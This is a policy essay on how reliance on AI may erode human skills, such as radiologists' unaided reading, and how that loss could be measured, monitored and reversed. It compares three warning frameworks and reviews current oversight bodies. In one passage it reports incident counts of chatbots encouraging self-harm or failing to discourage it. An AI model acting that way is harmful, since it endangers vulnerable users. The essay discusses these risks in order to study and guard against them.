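The strongest reason for caution is that AI already helps people. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists supported by AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the same difference held elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers in a year without AI. Its director would need a very good reason to switch AI off to protect skills that radiologists might need later.

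Early measures may also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": acting on limited evidence could produce useless or harmful policies, but waiting could leave society exposed. It adds that major laws typically take years to write and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. A law written for chatbots that give answers by default might take effect after most of them have switched to teaching.

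Society may also correct itself. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios, including Krook's, in which AI gradually weakens people's autonomy and nobody effectively resists. He argues that they include the feedback that worsens harm but omit the feedback that slows it, such as public opposition and organised conflict. There is plenty of historical support for his argument, and there are small examples in this field too. The US Naval Academy brought back celestial navigation without waiting for a disaster, and Stack Overflow banned AI answers within about a week.

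But people can only resist a loss they have noticed. A clerk who loses her job to AI knows it immediately and can join a union or vote for someone who promises to help. A radiologist may not know that good software is masking her decline. Jedlička's argument is therefore more reassuring about unemployment than about masked loss of skill. Publishing the results of tests taken without AI would help produce the public reaction he expects.

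A false alarm can also do damage. Jedlička cites the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing. If a government announced that AI was making radiologists worse at their jobs, good students might choose another speciality, leaving fewer skilled radiologists. Officials could reduce this risk by announcing retraining along with the problem.

On current evidence, these objections seem decisive against bans and accuracy caps. They are much weaker against measuring unaided performance or keeping up some practice, because neither takes much away from anyone.

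### Three proposals for warning and response

Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor slow, society-wide effects of AI. Three of these proposals differ in what they would measure and in how closely they tie a measurement to a response.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence over all three without any sudden takeover. To detect this, the paper proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the proportion of popular content that people mostly create, and the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. It also calls for similar measures for research and education.

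Most of these figures measure how much AI does, not how well people can manage without it. Even if AI wrote half of a country's news articles, readers might be as good as ever at judging them. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the critical thresholds lie. Their proposal therefore sets no triggers for action, but it does list possible responses, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on revenue generated by AI. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a rule the more value it sacrifices, and a country that acts alone may fall behind.

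One of their arguments suggests an indicator missing from the table, applications to training courses. They expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI might soon take over, so applications could fall years before the number of skilled workers does. Colleges already count applications every year, though pay and fashion also affect them.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose which indicators to watch. Experts list the milestones on the way to some major event and map which ones make others possible. A milestone that makes many others possible, or that every route to something important must pass through, is a "canary", or early warning sign. In one illustration, the event is large-scale manipulation of voters. People who run online political campaigns would say what holds them back, and language experts would map the advances that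 could remove those obstacles. If many routes depended on better detection of people's emotions from text, regulators would watch research on that.

The method's canaries are advances in AI, but it could also work for losses of human ability. Suppose doctors and hospital managers drew a map for radiology. "Trainees stop reading scans alone" might have arrows to "new consultants can't check the software", "nobody can teach unaided reading" and "the hospital can't operate during an outage". Those arrows would make it the canary, and a hospital could track it by counting how many scans each trainee read alone last month. The count would take less work than a test and would change earlier.

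Cremer and Whittlestone tried only part of their method. They mapped the route to human-level AI using interviews with 25 experts about the limits of current systems, but they drew the arrows themselves and say the result is far from definitive. They also point out that someone must choose the event beforehand, and that the method gives useful warning only if milestones are separated by a delay. They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, since monitoring a few false ones wastes less than missing a real one. That seems right for deciding what to monitor, but it doesn't justify a low threshold for expensive interventions.

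Duseja's Systemic Irreversibility Baseline would match each kind of harm to one of four responses. Harm that people can repair would get the usual remedies. Irreversible harm that stays local, such as one person's ruined reputation, would lead to strict liability, meaning that the company pays whether or not it was careless. Irreversible harm that spreads through society would call for precautions in the design of the technology. Job losses that occur because automation works as intended would call for economic policy such as retraining.

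The precautionary track would require developers to make human oversight traceable, set auditable limits on how uncertain a system can be in certain decisions, record where content came from, and add some friction to the interface. The friction requirement is the most relevant to epistemic harm. For instance, a chatbot might ask a student for her answer before giving its own.

Lost skill fits these tracks awkwardly. Like job loss, it can happen when a product works perfectly, but retraining displaced workers doesn't help a radiologist who still has her job. Friction might help her, but that remedy belongs to a track for faulty or harmful products. The framework would need a rule for harm that a good product does to its own users. The framework also classifies harms without measuring how close they are to becoming irreversible, so a regulator would still need an indicator.

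| Proposal | What it would measure | What a reading would trigger | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI's share of output, decisions and culture | Nothing specified in advance | No, the metrics are suggestions |
| *Artificial Canaries* | Milestones that lead to many others | Closer monitoring and public debate | One partial trial, with a map drawn by the two researchers |
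| Systemic Irreversibility Baseline | Whether a harm is repairable, and how far it spreads | Remedies, liability, design rules or economic policy | No, it is a design for regulators |

Cremer and Whittlestone's method looks like the best place to start. Experts would map how one loss leads to another, which would commit them to predictions that later data could prove wrong, and this would take little more than a few workshops. Duseja's idea of agreeing on the response in advance could then supply the triggers. The metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be useful background, mostly for measuring how many people a harm could reach.

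### Who monitors epistemic harm now?

Several official bodies cover part of the subject, but none appears to be responsible for measuring how well people perform without AI and responding when that performance falls.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a regular official review. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations (UN), the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who wrote it, had full control over its content. According to Computer Weekly, it discusses the risk that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and memory. But it summarises other people's research and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a preliminary report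 in July 2026, with sections on autonomy and on gaps in the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, mainly tests what advanced models can do. Its researchers have also worked on experiments that measure how much chatbots can change people's political views, which is closer to epistemic harm than most official work. But the institute doesn't appear to track what the public can do without AI.

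The EU has the most relevant legal powers. Under its AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and companies that make or use high-risk systems report to national authorities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. It presumably leaves out a gradual loss of skill, since there is no incident to report. The act also has rules on monitoring products after release, but neither it nor the accompanying code of practice specifies how to analyse the data.

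State laws in the United States are narrower. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most extreme events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over an AI system.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents collects them from news reports. Mengesha and colleagues say that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow, diffuse ones. Reporters may cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but not an accountant who slowly forgets how to reconcile a ledger. The OECD also runs PISA and the Survey of Adult Skills, so it has some of the best data on how well people perform unaided.

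Another problem with counting incidents is that the count can rise when more people use AI, even if AI becomes safer. If reports of some harm double while use triples, the harm per use has fallen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate use and harm separately. They call a trend "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use isn't.

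Their example shows how fragile the counts can be. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only 6 of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described individual people, so nearly all of the increase came from safety tests and broad statements by organisations. Their method sensibly includes an "unclassifiable" category for questions they can't answer from the evidence. Most kinds of epistemic harm would belong there today. As *The Watchtower Imperative* says of life stages with few recorded incidents, the lack of records reflects a lack of monitoring and isn't evidence of safety.

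AI researchers have also paid the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten were about threats to cognitive and mental health, and none was about deskilling. Technical documents from the main AI developers also had little on these threats. The search relied on keywords and left out medical and education journals, where much of the relevant work appears, so it shows neglect by people who build AI more than by science as a whole. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including that the law doesn't require such work, that these harms are difficult to spot early, and that academic researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities.

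### Keeping detection and recovery possible

Some safeguards are worth having whether or not the harm turns out to be serious, because without them nobody could detect or repair it. The most urgent is to preserve groups of people who don't use AI, or use it much less. A ministry could ask schools to volunteer, then choose some by lottery to go without AI for two years while the rest carry on as usual. The time limit matters because these pupils might miss real benefits. The ministry would also have to check whether they use AI at home. It would be easier to accept a lottery that decides the order in which schools get new AI tools, since every school would get them eventually.

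Regular unaided practice helps with both detection and recovery. If 100 clinics each did about 800 colonoscopies a year, the Polish centres' autumn pace, and did one in ten without AI, they would complete roughly 8,000 unaided procedures a year. That is just enough to detect a two-point fall in the adenoma detection rate from one year to the next. Each endoscopist would also stay in practice, and the clinics could still work if the software failed. One in ten might not be enough to keep skills sharp, but the same data would show that too.

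Institutions also need to keep people who can teach. Paying a few senior radiologists to keep teaching others to read scans unaided is much cheaper than rebuilding the speciality from manuals. Schools and forums can preserve baselines by keeping dated copies of marked essays and public posts.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots give feedback that exercises people's memory and reflection, and sometimes encourage people to stop using them. They see no obvious economic reason for companies to discourage use, so they also call for regulation and public information campaigns. A rule requiring companies to offer students a hints-first mode would be fairly cheap, but the mode would still need a public trial.

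Professional bodies should probably act first, because they already decide what their members must be able to do. A medical college can add a test taken without AI to its existing assessments without waiting for a new law, much as airlines check whether pilots can fly by hand. It can also tell which skills doctors still need, which a general AI regulator would struggle to judge. But its members may not want to fail their own tests, so someone outside the profession should see the results.

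Education ministries and exam boards have similar powers over schools, and more reason to act quickly, since children who never acquire a skill are harder to help later. National statistics offices would be well placed to run a yearly panel survey of adults, because they have experience with long-running surveys and don't sell AI. AI companies should supply usage records, with their users' consent, and let others do the measuring. The EU AI Office could ask the largest developers to include effects on users' abilities in the monitoring they already have to do, but it would first have to establish whether the law covers such effects.

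No single body can do all of this, and each could reasonably assume that another will do the parts it doesn't. A government could prevent those gaps by naming one office to collect the results, publish them every year and say whether any trigger has been reached. The office would need a budget that doesn't depend on AI companies and a legal duty to publish even embarrassing results, but it wouldn't need power over hospitals or schools.
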